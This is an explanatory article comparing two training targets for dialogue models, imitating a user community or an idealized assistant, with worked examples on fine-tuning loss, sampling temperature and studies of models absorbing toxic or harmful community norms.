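# Imitating the User Community or an Idealized Assistant: Choosing Training Targets for Dialogue Models

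## What are the two training targets, and where does the data come from?

A dialogue model is a language model trained to reply to people in conversation. ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples today, and they followed a generation of chatbots that mostly made small talk. Developers train these models on examples of replies, judgments about replies, or both, so they have to decide what a reply should be like. They can aim for a model that replies the way its future users reply to one another, or for one that replies as a good assistant would, even if none of those users writes that way.

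Suppose a tenant asks, "I moved out five weeks ago and my landlord still has my deposit. How do I get it back?" On a renters' forum, someone might answer, "Ha, good luck. Mine kept the lot for 'cleaning'. File in small claims, they always fold once the papers arrive." An assistant might answer, "The deadline for returning a deposit depends on where you live. If you tell me your state or country, I can be more exact. In the meantime, you can write to your landlord with the date you moved out and the amount you paid, and ask for an itemized list of deductions. If that doesn't work, small claims court is usually the next step."

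Both replies are invented, but most people will recognize the types. The forum user gives a quick reply, takes the tenant's side and generalizes from one landlord. That reply might still be more useful if local landlords really do give in. The assistant gives a longer reply, takes no side and asks for the most important fact.

The *community target* is to make a model reply the way members of the population it will serve do. If six in ten forum members would advise the tenant to go to court and one in ten would only make a joke, a model that meets the target gives those replies in about the same proportions. The *ideal-assistant target* is to make a model reply as a good assistant would, whether or not any user writes that way. Counting users' replies can't show that a model has met this target, because someone first has to define a good assistant.

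Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a "normative ideal" of an assistant that admits when it does not know what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person, and might refuse a request to harm somebody else. They think society will have to settle the details. On honesty, Askell and colleagues add that imitating what a humble expert would say is not enough, since the model has to be honest about its own abilities. For example, the forum reply "Mine kept the lot" is true when a tenant writes it but a fabrication when it comes from a model that has never rented anything.

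One problem with the community target is that the people who posted the replies are seldom the same group as the people the model will serve. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) suspect that Reddit users hesitate to answer an offensive comment unless they agree with it. If so, the replies come from a skewed sample of readers. A renters' forum presumably has a milder version of this problem, because tenants who got their deposits back easily have little reason to post.

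The two targets can also differ where nobody is rude or wrong. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from Polish models. Formal Polish e-mail style calls for a lowercase letter at the start of the line after "Dear Sir,". Real Polish e-mails vary on this, and so did the output of early versions of the models. Fewer than 100 carefully written e-mail examples were enough to make the models follow the rule. A developer with the community target would have kept the variation.

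### How a target enters training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer has a neural network predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text and adjusts the network to improve its predictions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports using 23.8 trillion tokens for one recent model, Beam. Web text includes many forum threads, so a pretrained model can already produce something like either reply to the tenant. But it doesn't consistently produce one or the other, and it may just as well continue the question with a second tenant's complaint.

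*Supervised fine-tuning* is further training of the pretrained model on pairs of prompts and replies, so that it learns to produce such replies. A reply that someone wrote or selected to show the model how it should answer is a *demonstration*. For a prompt x and a reply y, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, write the quantity that training minimizes as

−log π(y | x),

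averaged over the data, where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to that reply. The less likely the model was to write the reply, the larger the loss. Nothing in the formula mentions helpfulness, or forums. Put the forum reply in for y and the model becomes more likely to write like the forum. Put the assistant's reply in and it becomes more likely to write like the assistant. At this stage, choosing a target just is choosing y.

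*Preference data* are records of which of two or more replies a person or group judged better. Developers often use them to build a *reward model*, which is a model trained on preference data to score replies. Say it gives reply A the score r(A) and reply B the score r(B). It then predicts that a judge will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two replies have equal scores, a judge is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one. If one leads by two points, the predicted chance that a judge prefers it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the judges' actual choices. The dialogue model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring replies more frequent. Developers can also skip the reward model. Banerjee and colleagues use Direct Preference Optimization,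 which trains the dialogue model directly to raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

Unlike demonstrations, comparisons include examples of what not to do. Askell and colleagues trained models both ways to see when this helps. Learning from comparisons clearly beat imitation on tasks where answers range from worse to better, such as writing summaries, but it made little difference where an answer either passes or fails, as when code has to pass a test. Most conversation is surely closer to writing summaries. Comparisons are also easier for people to provide, since someone who could not draft a good letter to a landlord may still be able to pick the better of two.

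A single record can supply both a demonstration and a comparison. Banerjee and colleagues first trained on the winning reply from each comparison as a demonstration, then on the full comparison.

### Who writes, who judges, and by what standard

The common kinds of training data differ in who writes the replies, who judges them, and by what standard. People often don't separate these three choices when they say that a model learned from "human data" or "human preferences".

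| Kind of data | Who writes the replies | Who judges them | By what standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum replies | Forum members | No one, apart from moderators and the developer's filters | The forum's own norms |
| Upvotes | Forum members | Readers who vote | Whatever those readers like |
| Paid demonstrations | Hired writers | The developer's reviewers | The developer's instructions |
| Paid comparisons | Usually the model itself | Hired labelers | The developer's instructions, as labelers understand them |
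| Written specification | Usually a model | Usually another model, with people checking | A document the developer has written |

A reply written by a person can still have nothing to do with the community target. Pęzik and colleagues sorted their training examples by origin. People wrote or adapted 38,106 of them, about half; the team converted most of the rest from existing language resources, and models generated the remaining 7%. But the people were professional annotators hired by the project, and they wrote to the assistant's standard. The team notes the odd problem that human authors of such examples have to learn the style of language-model replies, which has become a register of its own.

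Labelers also judge replies by standards that other people set. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that labelers comparing two replies are typically judging which one better meets a criterion such as helpfulness or harmlessness, not reporting which one they would like as users. A labeler who would enjoy the forum joke can still mark the assistant's reply as more helpful, because labelers are instructed to judge helpfulness. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, had a typical division of labor. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that about 40 contractors wrote and ranked replies, while the researchers wrote the instructions and customers submitted most of the prompts.

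The table has no column for prompts because a community can supply every question in a data set without supplying any of the answers. Reflection AI's work on Beam is a current example. For one part of its fine-tuning data, the company began with prompts from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. It filtered them heavily and kept at most three identical prompts from any cluster of similar ones. Then, instead of using the original replies, it generated new conversations of up to 32 turns between a model acting as the assistant and a simulated user. On a smaller scale, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, took 70 test questions from Reddit's AskReddit forum but left out the answers, which they did not consider reliable.

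So a well-known community's presence in a list of sources is little evidence of the training target. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) describes the data set for Tulu 3, an open project, which has 939,344 examples chosen from more than 23 million candidate prompts. The data set includes WildChat, two collections written by people (OpenAssistant and No Robots), and synthetic prompts built around invented personas. To tell which target the mixture serves, one has to check where the replies in each part came from. Prompts also have some influence, because they determine which requests the model learns to answer. For that reason, Ouyang and colleagues count their customers among the people whose values shaped the model.

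A written specification is the standard furthest from what users actually do. Reflection AI ranks its principles in tiers. Safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant come first, and no instruction may override them. Accuracy and following instructions come next, and then helpfulness, which covers style and applies when there are no other instructions. The company trains on these principles using automatic checks, rubrics that a judge model applies, and reward models calibrated against human judgments.

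One of its exercises turns a principle in a document into a numerical reward. The principle is that the model should answer a factual question only when it knows the answer. A correct answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0.5, and a wrong answer scores 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering scores p on average, which is better than declining only when p is above one half. The model rarely declined at first, so Reflection AI had to add demonstrations of declining before the rewards could reinforce it. A forum would have been a poor source of these demonstrations, because people who don't know the answer to a question mostly scroll past it.

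### From social-media chatbots to assistants

Around 2020, the usual goal of chatbot research was something close to the community target, though nobody used the term. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained Google's chatbot Meena on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. They tracked its progress by perplexity, a measure of "how accurately it anticipates what people will say next". Human judges marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. For example, "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis" but is not specific. Versions of Meena that predicted people better also scored higher, and the relationship was nearly linear. The full system averaged 79% on the two marks, against 86% for people. The goal was to match human conversation, and neither mark measured whether a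 reply had helped anyone.

Other teams trained their models on Reddit conversations. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used 147 million exchanges from the site in *DialoGPT*, and Facebook's BlenderBot began with 1.5 billion Reddit examples, according to *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020). In a second stage, BlenderBot's developers chose much smaller sets of conversations for it to imitate, which crowdworkers had produced to show skills such as empathy and the use of knowledge. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) reports that this kind of tuning could also reduce bad traits, such as toxicity, that a model had learned from the larger corpus.

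The goal changed in 2021 and 2022. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic set out to build a general assistant, and their simplest method used no data from a user community. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and a helpful AI, about 4,600 words in total, and placed them before the user's message. This prompt was enough to get assistant-like behavior from a pretrained model. They thought the method was limited, because a prompt may only teach a model to imitate some blend of what its training data already contain. In 2022, InstructGPT used paid demonstrations and paid comparisons, a combination that later assistants built on.

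Since then, models have taken over much of the writing and judging, largely because they are cheaper. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human preference example costs at least $1.30 and a synthetic one between one and two cents. Pęzik and colleagues warn that replies generated by a finished assistant can pass on that assistant's biases and preferences, so a developer who uses synthetic replies may also be training toward another company's ideal.

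Imitating users is still useful when the goal is resemblance, as with the simulated users that researchers use to train and test assistants. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) fine-tuned two small Llama models on 343,951 WildChat conversations to write the user's side. These models imitate how people write to an assistant rather than to one another, but the aim is still likeness. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also fine-tuned a simulator on users' messages, taken from conversations with two OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. An assistant that had learned to work with those users might do worse with others, so the researchers trained a second simulator on conversations from another period and with other assistants, and reserved it for testing.

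## What does a model copy when it is trained on a community's replies?

Because of its loss function, supervised fine-tuning on a community's replies makes a model reproduce good and bad replies in the proportions people posted them. Developers can change these proportions afterwards, most simply by making the model favor its most likely replies. This can make the model more accurate than any of the people it learned from, or much less accurate than their average, depending on the kinds of mistakes those people make.

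### The loss and its minimum

Fine-tuning minimizes the average of −log π(y | x) over the training replies. Take one prompt that many forum members have answered, and let q(y) be the share of answers that consist of reply y. The average loss on that prompt is

−Σ q(y) log π(y | x),

summed over all the replies.

Moving a small amount of probability from reply A to reply B raises the loss from A in proportion to q(A)/π(A) and lowers the loss from B in proportion to q(B)/π(B). The move reduces the total loss whenever B has the larger ratio, so the loss is at its minimum only when every reply has the same ratio. Since q and π each add up to one, that ratio has to be 1. The best possible model therefore gives each reply exactly as often as the forum does.

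Suppose 60% of the replies to the tenant with the missing deposit recommend small claims court, 30% recommend the local housing office and 10% only make a joke. A model that matches these shares has an average loss of 0.90 (using natural logarithms). A model that recommends small claims court 69% of the time and jokes only 1% of the time is probably more useful to tenants, but its loss is 1.04. Further training on these replies would therefore push the share of jokes back toward 10%.

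Real training only approximates this. Most forum questions appear once and get a handful of replies, so a model has to estimate the shares from similar questions. Its replies also depend on context, so the same question might get a different mix of replies on a landlords' forum.

### Whose replies they are

The loss gives every reply equal weight, whoever wrote it. A member who posts a thousand replies therefore has a thousand times the influence of a member who posts one, and people who only read have none. This matters if frequent posters differ from everyone else, as several large data sets suggest.

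Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, analyzed 260 million comments by 6.2 million users of Naver News, South Korea's largest news site. The most active 10% of commenters wrote about half of the comments, and the least active half wrote 15%. The researchers used a language model to classify a sample of comments as civil, uncivil (rude or insulting) or hateful (aimed at a social group). Comments by the least active 40% of commenters were 61% civil and 6% hateful, while those by the most active 1% were 40% civil and 15% hateful. The gap was widest in political news, and news comments are probably harsher than most online comments.

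Reddit shows a similar concentration. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) cites platform data in which 3.1% of accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months. Those accounts wrote 33.3% of all content on the site, toxic or not. This is partly because people who post more have more chances to post at least one toxic comment. A comment counts as severely toxic here only if nine in ten people would find it toxic. If the threshold is lowered to five in ten, the share of accounts rises to 33.1%.

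The opinions expressed in a community can also differ from those its members hold. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, surveyed members of twelve political communities on Reddit about topics members considered acceptable to discuss. People who believed they were in the minority stayed silent 72.1% of the time and were half as likely to post as people who believed they were in the majority. On r/politics, a large forum for US political news, 74.4% of the shared links had a liberal slant, while 58.6% of active members described themselves as liberal. Self-silencing may not explain the whole gap, because some people like sharing links more than others do. But whatever the cause, a model trained on what people post there would learn from links that have a liberal slant 74.4% of the time.

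The reasons people stay quiet are harder to study, because silent members leave no record. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) therefore recruited 520 Americans into six new private Reddit communities and surveyed them weekly for four weeks. Participants who never commented were more likely to find the discussions toxic and disrespectful. Among those who did comment, people who found the discussions toxic wrote more. Reminders to stay civil did not make participation more equal, but paying people $2 for each day they commented did. Hiring people to write replies may thus change who writes as well as what they write.

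Baheti and colleagues suspect that people on Reddit mostly answer an offensive comment when they agree with it. If so, this would add a further skew that depends on the prompt. A developer can correct for some of these skews, for instance by capping the number of training replies from any one account, but no cap or reweighting can recover the replies of people who never posted.

### Temperature

A trained model assigns probabilities to replies, and software then draws a reply at random according to them. Developers can adjust the draw with a setting called *sampling temperature*, written τ. If p(y) is the model's probability for reply y, the adjusted probability is

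p_τ(y) ∝ p(y)^(1/τ).

Sampling at temperature τ raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. Below 1, common replies become more common and rare ones rarer. In the limit as τ approaches 0, the model always gives its most likely reply.

Say the tenant asks how many days a landlord has to return a deposit, and the legal limit is 30. On one forum, 40% of members answer 30 and the rest guess, with 15% each answering 14, 21, 45 and 60. These wrong answers are *scattered errors*, mistakes that differ from person to person. On another forum, 40% also answer 30, but the other 60% all answer 60 because that was the limit until the law changed. This is a *shared error*, a single mistake that many members make.

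A model that matches either forum is right 40% of the time. Sampling at temperature τ = 0.5 squares each answer's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. On the first forum, the squares are 0.16 for the right answer and 0.0225 for each of the four wrong ones, so the right answer's share rises to 0.16 / 0.25, or 64%. On the second, the squares are 0.16 for the right answer and 0.36 for the single wrong one, so the right answer's share falls to 0.16 / 0.52, or 31%.

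| Temperature | Correct with scattered errors | Correct with a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 40% | 40% |
| τ = 0.5 | 64% | 31% |
| τ = 0.2 | 97% | 12% |

Most members are wrong on both forums, but the right answer can still be the most common one if no single wrong answer is given as often. Drawing many replies from the model and taking the most frequent answer does not help when a wrong answer is more probable than the right one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, in this case, the chance of the vote returning the right answer falls to zero as the number of draws grows.

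The table is idealized because it treats each reply as one choice. Real models choose one token at a time and apply the temperature to each choice. The outcome differs because, as *Power-SMC* (2026) explains, this rescales the probabilities at every token instead of once over complete replies. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a small example in which each reply has two tokens, each either *a* or *b*. The first token is *a* with 60% probability and *b* with 40%. After *a*, the second token is *a* with 90% probability, while after *b*, both tokens are equally likely. At τ = 0.5, adjusting whole replies leaves 21% of the probability on replies that start with *b*. Adjusting token by token leaves 31%, because the first adjustment depends only on the 60% and 40% probabilities, not on how uncertain the second token is after *b*.

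For forum replies, the difference between applying temperature to whole replies and applying it token by token matters mainly because people phrase the same answer in different ways. Suppose 60% of members give the right deadline in three wordings, 20% each, while the 40% who are wrong all use the same sentence. Applying τ = 0.5 to whole replies cuts the share of right answers from 60% to 43%, because each right wording is less common than the wrong one. But if every reply begins with the number of days, applying the same temperature token by token raises that share to 69%, because the number is sampled before the rest of the wording.

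Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found this kind of problem in practice in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. They had models write several solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. Adjusting whole solutions before the vote, at the equivalent of τ = 0.25, lowered scores in seven of nine model-benchmark combinations, by up to 18.5 percentage points. In one typical case, the correct solutions gained probability overall, but the strongest wrong answer gained more.

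### When a model beats the people it imitates

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the case of scattered errors into a general result about how a model can outperform everyone it imitates. They call any source of training data an expert, however weak. There are k experts, each with a probability distribution f_i over answers, and a reward measures how good each answer is. As with the forum, a perfectly trained model learns the average of the experts' distributions. At τ = 1 its expected reward R is therefore the average of theirs:

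R(model) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i).

An average can't exceed its largest member, so plain imitation never beats the best expert in this setting. At low temperatures, the model instead gives the answer with the most combined support. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if always giving the best-supported answer would. (Their temperature formula differs slightly from the one above, but the two agree as τ approaches 0.) This condition holds, for example, when a single expert knows the right answers but makes random mistakes. It also holds when each member of a group is reliable on one part of the subject and guesses at random on the rest.

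The assumptions, all strong, are that every expert is equally likely to answer any given question, that the model has unlimited data and fits it perfectly, and that every kind of question it faces at test time appeared in training. The participation figures show that forums badly violate the first assumption.

The researchers tested the idea by training models to predict the next move in Lichess chess games, using only players rated below a cutoff. At a sampling temperature (τ) of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at roughly 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from. The researchers think this is because those players' moves were less varied, and their measurements of common positions support that explanation. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions where a weak player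 might blunder, as one would expect if the model is canceling out individual mistakes. They add that canceling mistakes is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), divides the ways a model can outperform its sources into three types. It calls the chess result *skill denoising* and reproduces it with simulated experts writing about fictional people and places. GPT-2, a small early language model, learned from 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. It answered over 80% of questions correctly at low temperature, but stayed near the experts' level at a temperature of 1.

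Abreu and colleagues doubt that real errors are usually this independent, because people without expertise often share the same misconceptions. Language models share errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models may well share more errors than people do, since they learn from overlapping text, but tenants who read the same outdated web page can also make the same mistake.

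*Skill selection* can work even when errors are shared, provided people write mostly about what they know. Suppose one forum member gives correct answers about deposits 90% of the time and about repairs 30% of the time, and another member is the reverse. If both answer everything equally often, a model that imitates them at τ = 1 is right 60% of the time. If each writes 90% of the replies on their own subject, the model is right 84% of the time on both subjects, while each member still averages 60%. Lowering the temperature isn't necessary, because the model copies the better member more often on each subject. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that beating both requires

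E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r is an expert's expected reward on a question, g is the probability that the expert is the one who answers it, and E is the average over questions. In other words, the better expert has to be the one who answers more, at least on balance.

Forums meet this condition to some extent, since people who know nothing about deposits tend to skip questions about them. But the Naver figures are a reason for caution. If people post a lot because they are angry, the frequent posters on a subject may know less about it than those who post rarely, and the model would then copy the worse source more often.

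*Skill generalization* means combining what several experts know to answer questions that none of them could answer alone. Abreu and colleagues tested a small Llama model on questions that required one fact from each of two experts. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right.

### Norms and tone

All these results need a reward that doesn't depend on how many people gave an answer. The law determines the answer to the deposit question, and the rules of chess determine who won, but no comparable standard determines whether a reply to an upset tenant should be blunt or gentle, or whether a joke is welcome. In such cases, lowering the temperature still moves the model toward the most common reply, but we have no reason to expect that reply to be better.

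The Naver figures show how much then depends on whose manner is the most common. Treat civil, uncivil and hateful as three possible replies, and apply τ = 0.2. A model that matched the least active 40% of commenters would go from 61% civil to 95%. A model that matched the most active 1% would go from 45% uncivil to 64%, and the civil share would shrink from 40% to 36%. Hateful comments would nearly vanish from both, because they are a minority in each group. So low temperature is a decent filter against rare abuse, and it makes things worse where rudeness is the usual manner. (A real model works with tokens instead of three categories, so the actual numbers would be different.)

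A low temperature also moves the model away from the community target. If half of a forum's members are blunt, 30% are warm and 20% joke around, a model at τ = 0.2 would be blunt 92% of the time, so it would mostly imitate the most typical members instead of the whole community. A developer who wants to preserve a community's variety has to keep the temperature near 1 and accept the bad replies too.

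Some evidence suggests that low temperature helps less where answers aren't simply right or wrong. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested it on three models. It raised accuracy on competition math for all three, in one case from 49.8% to 62.8%. On AlpacaEval, where another model judges how helpful replies to open-ended requests are, that model's score fell from 7.1 to 5.3, while the other two improved. This is weak evidence about manners, because it covers only three models and AlpacaEval tests helpfulness rather than tone.

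The theory does apply to norms that members share but often fail to follow. If nearly everyone on a forum thinks that replies to beginners should be patient, and people lapse in different ways on bad days, then the lapses are scattered errors, and the most common reply could be more patient than any one member is over a year of posting. Choosing the most common reply doesn't help when people disagree about the norm, or when most of them break it in the same way. In the Polish e-mails, for example, a low temperature would produce whichever letter case most writers use after the greeting, lowercase or capital, whatever the style rule is.

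## Which norms and tones do models take from community replies?

A model that matches a community's replies also matches how those replies depend on the comment before them. On Reddit, people who reply to an offensive comment agree with it unusually often, and models trained on Reddit conversations have learned to do the same. Models also pick up a community's emotional tone and politics, though what they learn doesn't always match what the community's name suggests.

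### Agreeing with offensive comments

Baheti and colleagues measured this in 2021 with ToxiChat, a set of 2,000 Reddit threads. Half came from across Reddit and half from subreddits (individual forums) with a record of toxicity. Because offensive comments are rare in a random sample, the researchers drew half of the threads at random and chose the rest from those whose last comment a classifier rated as offensive. They then had DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, and GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model from 2020, each add a reply to every thread.

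Five crowdworkers read each thread and marked which comments were offensive, meaning toxic, rude or disrespectful toward a person or group, and whether each comment agreed with the ones before it. People agreed with offensive comments in 42% of their replies to them, compared with 13% for safe comments. In 5 million Reddit threads from a six-month period, labeled by classifiers, people again agreed about three times as often with offensive comments. DialoGPT and GPT-3 showed the same tendency less strongly, and were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

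Agreement matters because a reply can be offensive without containing an offensive word. Suppose someone on the renters' forum writes that people from a certain country wreck every flat they live in. "Yep, seen it myself" is inoffensive on its own, but as a reply it endorses the insult. The crowdworkers seem to have seen it this way, since they marked 91% of the Reddit replies that agreed with an offensive comment as offensive too.

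The crowdworkers often disagreed about whether one comment agreed with another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was only 0.22 for stance, and 0.18 on the models' replies. About a quarter of DialoGPT's replies made no sense in context, which probably contributed to the disagreement. The researchers counted a reply as agreeing if two of the five workers thought so, and a stricter majority vote would probably have lowered both the 42% and the 13%. The gap between them is more trustworthy, because the same rule applies to both figures and the combined labels closely matched those of a careful in-house annotator on 40 threads. The gap would still be too large if workers were quicker to see agreement in an offensive thread.

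GPT-3 produced 389 offensive replies in 2,000 threads, compared with 179 for DialoGPT. The researchers only prompted GPT-3. The prompt said that a Reddit conversation between several people followed, and the model generated the next comment. Anything it had learned about how such threads go came from pretraining, so its result is not evidence about fine-tuning.

DialoGPT's developers had tried to prevent offensive replies by removing training threads that contained offensive phrases. This seems to have worked on swearing. Only 3% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40% of GPT-3's and 66% of Reddit users'. (Baheti and colleagues had no unfiltered DialoGPT to compare it with, so the filter's exact effect is unknown.)

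A phrase filter can't do much about harmful agreement, because the harm depends on the comment being answered. "Exactly" is harmless after a recipe but not after an insult, so lists of offensive phrases don't include it. The filter drops a thread only if someone in it uses a listed phrase, and many contemptuous comments contain none. The remaining threads still include replies that agree with such comments, and a model trained to match this data learns to agree with them too.

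Polite training data didn't solve the problem either. Facebook pretrained Blender on Reddit, then trained it on about 5,000 friendly conversations between crowdworkers. Two annotators compared Blender's replies to 250 offensive threads with those of DialoGPT and two versions of DialoGPT that Baheti and colleagues had modified to behave better.

| Model | Offensive replies | Replies that agree |
|---|---|---|
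| DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% |
| Blender | 13.6% | 26.0% |
| DialoGPT, tuned further on safe and neutral replies | 18.4% | 17.2% |
| DialoGPT, with control labels | 22.8% | 21.6% |

Blender was the least offensive model, and it also agreed the most. Many of its replies opened with something like "I know right?" A model that has learned from crowdworkers to sympathize with whoever is speaking will also sympathize with someone who is insulting a third party, so the curated data may have made the community's habit of agreeing worse.

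The modified versions of DialoGPT achieved little. Tuning on replies that classifiers had labeled safe and neutral cut agreement from 21.2% to 17.2%. That difference of ten replies out of 250 could easily be chance, although the drop in offensive replies is more convincing. For another version, the researchers added control labels such as "safe" and "neutral" to the training replies, then requested those labels when the model wrote. Its rate of agreement did not improve. In an automatic test on 500 threads, tuning on safe replies without regard to stance even raised agreement, from 13.8% to 18.4%. Apparently, training on polite replies doesn't teach a model to withhold agreement unless those replies also withhold it.

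Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Cringe Loss* that people online also often answer one toxic remark with another. They tested a small version of Blender trained on Reddit. When they gave it toxic comments from Wikipedia, a classifier judged only 59.4% of its replies safe.

Instead of deleting bad replies from the training data, they kept them as examples of what not to write. For each token in a bad reply, the model draws an alternative from its own most likely candidates. The loss on that token is

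log(1 + e^(s⁻ − s⁺)),

where s⁻ is the model's score for the bad token and s⁺ is its score for the alternative. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the alternative leads by three points, it is about 0.05, so training pushes the bad token below the alternatives. Ordinary fine-tuning on good replies continues alongside.

The share of safe replies rose to 94.5%. The researchers then had a classifier label the model's own replies as good or bad and trained the model on those too, which raised the share to 99.9%. The same classifier graded the final test, which inflates that figure, but the method also scored well on an independent safety tool. The replies can be strange. The model answered one obscene insult with sympathy, then added, "Do you have any pets? I have a cat." No one on a forum would reply like that, so by this point the model is imitating an ideal assistant, a bit clumsily,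 rather than the community.

### Emotional tone

The effect of community replies on tone also appears in models more recent than DialoGPT and Blender. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) collected 16 million comments from 112 subreddits related to well-being in cities. They used the comments to tune Granite 4.1, a 3-billion-parameter model from IBM, to reply as a member of a given community would.

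They grouped users into communities in five ways: by subreddit, by which subreddits they have in common, by what they write about, by a mixture of shared subreddits and topics, and by who replies to whom. For each way of grouping, they trained one adapter (a small set of extra weights added to the model) on the ten largest communities and named the community in the prompt. They also trained an adapter on all the data without distinguishing communities.

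| Training | Sentiment divergence | Lexical variety | Resemblance to real text | Recognizability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | 0.263 | 0.025 | n/a |
| All communities pooled | 0.090 | 0.107 | 0.239 | n/a |
| Grouped by subreddit | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.079 | 0.262 |
| By subreddits in common | 0.078 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.239 |
| By the mixture | 0.113 | 0.106 | 0.157 | 0.224 |
| By who replies to whom | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.164 | 0.167 |
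| By what users write about | 0.073 | 0.117 | 0.205 | 0.132 |

*Sentiment divergence* compares how positive or negative the model's replies are with how positive or negative the community's are. A simple word-based tool scores every reply, which gives one distribution of scores for the model, P, and one for the community, Q. If M is the average of the two distributions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

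½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

KL(P‖M) is the extra loss from predicting P's scores with M's probabilities instead of P's own, like the gap between 0.90 and 1.04 in the example of the forum that jokes 10% of the time. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Tuning on community replies reduced the divergence from 0.302 to between 0.067 and 0.113, so the adapters closed roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the gap in tone.

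The replies also became more repetitive. Their *lexical variety*, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, fell from 0.263 to about 0.1. Some of this may be accurate imitation, because forum members rely on stock phrases too, but Ghaffari and colleagues give no figure for the real comments, so it's hard to tell how much. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favors common wording. The untuned model had the same setting, but a low temperature reduces variety more if the model has learned that a few short replies are very common.

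The researchers measured *resemblance* with MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how much two collections of text overlap. For *recognizability*, they trained a classifier to guess which of the ten communities a generated reply was meant for. Random guessing would score about 0.1. Across the five groupings, the two measures rank the adapters in exactly opposite orders. The subreddit adapter's replies are the easiest to recognize and the least like real comments, while the reverse is true of the adapter for groups based on what users write about.

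One possible reason is that people only occasionally write in ways typical of their communities. Most of what a member of a cycling forum writes could have come from anyone, so a model that brings up bike lanes in every reply is easy to recognize but unlike the forum's real members. The groupings may also explain part of the pattern. The groups based on what users write about overlapped the most, so even their real members might be hard to tell apart. The evidence is limited to five adapters of a single model.

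A developer who wants a model to imitate the community should care more about resemblance than recognizability, because a caricature can be instantly recognizable too. The adapter trained on everyone at once had the best resemblance score, 0.239, but that score is based on only 200 replies, against 2,000 for each of the five groupings. The untuned model's replies were closest in meaning to what members had actually written in the same place, with a BERTScore of 0.829 compared with about 0.80 for the adapters. So tuning improved the tone but didn't bring the content closer to what members wrote.

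In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) studied diet communities that show tone can also be a poor guide to a community's norms. They identified six communities on Twitter from who retweets whom. One promoted eating disorders, another criticized diet culture, and the other four discussed topics such as keto diets and weight-loss drugs. For each community, they tuned a Llama-3 model on up to 10,000 tweets, using the exact tweet as the reply to a prompt such as "What would you tweet?" For comparison, they showed an untuned model 250 of the community's tweets and asked it to write more. The tuned models came closer to the emotional tone and toxicity of most of the communities. An annotator who knew these communities well picked the tuned model's tweet as the better match in 248 of 300 pairs.

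The angry critics of diet culture posted the most toxic tweets. The community that promoted eating disorders was milder in tone, but its norms were far more dangerous, since members encouraged one another to starve. On a clinical screening questionnaire, the model tuned on this community's tweets scored 45.0 for concern about weight and shape and met all three of the other warning criteria, while the model tuned on the critics' tweets scored 13.3 and met none. Filtering these tweets for toxicity would therefore remove more from the critics than from the community that promoted eating disorders.

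These questionnaire results describe only the models. No community members answered the same questions, because screening people in such communities is impractical and possibly unethical. The researchers also kept only the tweets that were most predictable to another language model and took the most common of 50 answers to each question, so the models probably represent each community's most typical voice. What people post also differs somewhat from what they approve of. Researchers test approval in other ways, for example by having models predict upvotes.

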